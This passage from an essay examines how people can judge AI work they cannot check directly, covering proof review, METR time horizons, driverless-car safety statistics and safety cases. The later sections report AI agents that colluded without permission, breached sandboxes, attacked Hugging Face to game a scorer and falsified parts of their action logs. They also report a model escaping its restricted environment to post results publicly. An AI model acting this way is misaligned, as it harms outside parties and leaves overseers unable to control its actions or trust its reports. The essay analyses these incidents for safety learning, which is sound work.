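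Outside review has been slow because the manuscripts are hard to read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said he would have binned it as a journal editor. Mathematicians usually establish that a proof is correct by having other experts follow the argument, and that method had stopped working for this paper. His reaction isn't evidence of a mistake, since an unreadable proof may still be correct.

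AI reviewers can read faster than human reviewers, and they find errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an automated checker that runs on a language model. It found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's own review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the preprints' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

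The same work shows that many AI reviewers can miss the same error. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked an early draft of a number theory proof about the Manin constant in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching it, the chance of all twelve missing it would be 1 in 4,096. Either the error was much harder to spot than that, or the reviewers tended to miss the same errors. These examples are selected successes for OSVerify, so they don't show how many errors it misses.

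For now, a Lean proof with a carefully checked statement is much better evidence than any number of favourable reviews. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and published the result in Lean. Experts were still assessing it at the end of the month, but some members of the Lean community already had full confidence in it (Vedomosti's *FT*, 2026), which would once have taken years.

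Few questions outside mathematics and programming have this advantage. Engineers could prove in Lean that an airlock's software never opens both doors at once, but they couldn't prove that the seals will last twenty years, because the proof would only be as good as its assumptions about the materials. No one has formally stated what it means for a town's charter to be fair.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

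When developers can't judge an answer, they sometimes ask instead how difficult a task the system can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They recorded how long people needed for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

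P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, σ is the logistic function used in reward models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 27% of two-hour tasks and 73% of half-hour tasks.

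The scale lets people compare systems that are years apart, and unlike an exam, it has no maximum score. However, METR averages the times of people who succeeded, so a task that no human can do can't be placed on the scale.

Long tasks are a problem even when people can do them, because measuring how long people take requires so much work. If METR wanted three people to try each of 50 month-long tasks, at 160 working hours per attempt, it would need 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. METR has measured human times for few of its longest tasks and has had to estimate the rest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have reached that range, so the measurements have become least precise for the models people most want to measure.

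A long horizon also doesn't show that the work meets standards the scoring leaves out. In a small test that METR published in August 2025, an AI agent attempted 18 real software tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work, for example because it lacked documentation or tests of its own. Newer models would probably do much better. But experienced programmers could spot the problems in this code only because they knew what usable code looks like, and people planning a Martian town would have no such experience.

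The horizon is therefore most useful as a warning. If a system can do tasks that take people several days, its developers should expect it to produce plans too long for them to check in an afternoon. They can't use the horizon to decide whether to accept a particular plan.

### Matching the check to the kind of work

The kind of work the system is doing determines which of these checks developers can use. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was informative, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, has no experiments or formal methods, so people have to judge an argument by thinking about it.

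Developers can measure an airlock's leak rate, so they hardly need human judges, consistency checks or debates to evaluate a system that tries to reduce it. The main risk is that the system lowers the measured rate in a way they didn't intend. METR's success rates have the same strength and weakness.

Explaining why the seals wear out is normal science. Developers can score the system's forecasts against new experiments and have Lean check its mathematics. Debate may also help because each side can point to data that the judge can look up, like quotations from a story. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such work because people have a good record of evaluating it. Judging by the 722 manuscripts, the volume of results may be as big a problem as their difficulty.

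Writing the settlement's charter is mostly conceptual work. Forecasting could help with parts of it, such as whether a voting rule will lead to deadlock, but the charter as a whole can be checked only for consistency and by human judgement, perhaps with the help of a debate. Carlsmith considers "humans think about it" a comparatively weak method, and humanity's record of reaching agreement is much poorer in conceptual fields than in others. Wen and colleagues' worry is also most serious here, because a judge who is persuaded by a bad argument may never discover the mistake.

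People who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge the process that produced it. Developers could test whether a system reasons honestly and well on questions they can check, and study how well the results generalize to questions they can't check. Carlsmith thinks such tests could be very informative as long as the system isn't deliberately misleading the people who run them. He adds that companies face the same difficulty when they try to automate other work that is hard to evaluate, so they have a commercial reason to solve it. But he warns that mistakes in AI safety may do more harm than mistakes elsewhere, and that the solutions might come too late.

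His main hope is that AI systems will first do a great deal of experimental work, including on better methods of oversight, which people could then use to evaluate conceptual research. But an experiment on oversight needs questions with known answers, and philosophy has few. Researchers could look for old disputes that once seemed purely philosophical but that science later settled. For example, they could have a model trained only on writing from before 1850 argue about the origin of species, and see whether its judges end up closer to what biologists now believe.

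This would be harder for values. Researchers could use the arguments over slavery, since nearly everyone now accepts the same answer, and test whether a debate would have led judges with the beliefs of 1750 to reach it. A good result would show that the method can move people towards today's values, but those values might themselves need correcting in the case of the Martian charter.

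## Records of deployed systems

Once a system is deployed, its developers can count its failures as well as predict them. The record of its use may eventually replace the missing human precedent, at least for questions about what works. This takes longer when failures are rare or when future use differs from past use.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has run n times without failing. If each run has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. It equals 5% when

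p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The same rule gave the 3% limit for a Go program that had won 100 games out of 100.

After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%, which is good enough for many purposes. But planners would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure to show that a Martian town's air supply had less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. After ten years without a failure in a single town, the limit would still be about 26% a year.

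The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A thousand copies of one program may share a fault that one event triggers in all of them, so running them for a day provides less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Ten good years with fifty residents might also be a poor guide to the first year with five thousand.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive

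3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

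Injuries are much more common than deaths, so developers can compare injury rates sooner. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this for Waymo in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*:

1. They counted the crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, whoever was at fault.
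2. They calculated a human crash rate for the same areas from police records and estimates of miles driven, leaving out motorways.
3. They adjusted the human rate for injuries that people never report to the police, and for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most.
4. They compared the two rates for each type of crash.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. I think this is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on those streets. However, the researchers worked for Waymo, and their adjustments depend on estimates of crashes and mileage that nobody recorded directly. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a careful driver would be smaller.

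The evidence about deaths is weaker. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 2.2 deaths over the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by early 2026, and would have an 11% chance of none. Waymo also keeps changing its software and moving into new cities, so some of the older miles may no longer resemble current use.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the workers fell behind. The cars had presumably met single dark lights before, but that experience hadn't tested whether enough workers would be available when many lights failed at once. A comparison of crashes would also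 miss most of this problem, because it doesn't count cars that block a street without crashing.

### The Hugging Face incident

People had been driving for more than a century before driverless cars arrived, which provides a standard to judge the cars against and a record of what goes wrong. There is no such record for large groups of AI agents working together. In July 2026, OpenAI learned something about how such groups can behave when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

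The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on isolated computers, with each agent expected to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

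The agents' main aim was to do well on the test. Many of them had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had found a way to cheat but believed the scoring program would detect it, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how the program worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this kind of cheating, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

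The agents behaved in several ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not prepared it for:

- Agents with different tasks worked together without permission and divided up the work. In a random sample of 30, METR found nine with assignments that could be traced back to a single agent.
- Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.
- They accepted goals and permission from one another. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to.
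- Some falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the tampering as mostly aimed at the automated scorer. Some agents refused to join the attack or objected to particular tactics. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

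Much of this combined known behaviors in a new way. Developers already knew that models cheat on tests, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so. OpenAI now thinks this training carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. The effect resembles emergent misalignment, except that the original training taught something useful.

### One incident or seven hundred

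The incident proves that groups of agents can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often they do. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and misleading messages from other agents. A detailed account of this one attack could read the same whether similar conditions led to an attack once in ten large tests or once in a thousand.

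The number of agents doesn't solve this problem, because they were copies of a few models and influenced one another, so their decisions were far from independent. For estimating how often such a group forms and attacks someone, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700. Similarly, a doctor who reports that a drug harmed one patient gives other doctors a reason to look for more cases, but they can't calculate the risk until they know how many people took the drug.

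OpenAI's models were also running without the safeguards the company uses in its public products. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, adding the normal ChatGPT software and instructions made the model over 100 times less likely to try to compromise its surroundings. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but internal tests that omit those safeguards don't get this protection.

The investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in its report. The investigators spent only six days at the company and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents involved in it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

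### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen smaller versions of the same behaviour for weeks. Its technical report gives this sequence:

1. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
2. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and other cases of forbidden internet access.
3. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
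4. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.
5. On 8 July, agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI agrees that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response.

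After the overload, the security team fixed the weaknesses in the software, but the agents still tended to look for such weaknesses. Similarly, after KataGo's developers trained it to resist one attack, new adversaries found variations. In a familiar domain, people can often recognise a small failure as an early stage of a large one because they have seen the large one before. OpenAI's staff had no earlier case to compare with the notes their agents were leaving.

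OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had by then studied the incident and improved its monitors to detect this type of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers knew nothing about.

### Turning incidents into tests

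OpenAI had already tried learning from smaller incidents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The company gave some employees access and watched what happened. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results publicly.

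OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

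This is a sensible procedure, and it found problems that the earlier tests had missed. But replaying old incidents mainly shows whether the safeguards work on those incidents. In its account, published on 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. On the same day, it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements could be true, because this much larger failure came from another part of OpenAI's operations, cybersecurity tests that weren't using such monitoring.

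After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff now have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

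On 20 September, a model in training nevertheless got limited internet access through a different weakness. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The harm was apparently much smaller this time, perhaps because the new measures helped, but one incident is too little evidence to say.

### Arguing for safety in advance

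Eight days later, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to reinforcement learning, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it.

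A simple safety case for a training run might rely on three safeguards against harm to outsiders: the model is unlikely to try to escape, the isolation would probably hold if it did, and staff would probably stop it if the isolation failed. These safeguards may not fail independently, because a model determined and skilled enough to break out may also be better at avoiding its monitors. If each had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together in one run in a million if the failures were independent, but in one run in a hundred if they always coincided. In July, the agents tried to escape, the isolation failed and the relevant monitors weren't running.

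The evidence for each safeguard also has to apply to the next model. Suppose 300 attempts to break the isolation have failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1% for attackers of that kind, but this bound doesn't apply to a more capable model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges this difficulty. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the complexity that comes with new levels of capability makes it hard for safety cases to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

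Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would make it harder for one enthusiastic manager to ignore a warning. But the managers it lists, such as the head of research and the chief scientist, all work for the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover how companies use a model after training.

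By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that its most advanced models now train without live internet access, while other models keep trying to break the isolation. This reduces the potential harm from unforeseen model behavior.

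On 30 November, the company went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably, before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

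Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it may be a poor measure of what a model can do beyond the human record, because the test text is usually human writing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence also leaves open who would enforce them.

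### When people can learn from failures

Learning from incidents works best when failures are small, visible and reversible. Developers can then let a system make mistakes, find out why they happened and correct it before much harm is done. But even a minor failure may be only partly reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted publicly, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-breaking entries built on them. Their spread did no harm in this case, but it would have if the model had published a dangerous biological design.

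The method gives no reliable warning of the first large failure. Small failures sometimes come first, as they did at OpenAI, but a large one can have a different cause and no visible early stage. In January 1954, a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air. Engineers made dozens of changes for the causes they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up. Everyone on board both planes died. Investigators eventually found that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal, and aircraft makers learned from this.

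Investigators can learn more from a failure if they look for its causes as well as its sequence of events. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to ask which training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation of the July attack didn't cover these questions, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI.

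Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and was another of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This warning was unusually easy to understand because the July agents described their plans openly in their reasoning. Byrnes expects correction by trial and error to stop working once systems can plan around it, and a record of such a system's behaviour might show no problems only because the system had done so.

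People can sometimes make early failures reversible. A Martian settlement could start with fifty residents and keep a ship ready to take them all home, so that they could abandon a bad design before it killed anyone. Their experience would be valuable, but because they could leave, it might be of little use for predicting how the same institutions would work for fifty thousand people who couldn't.
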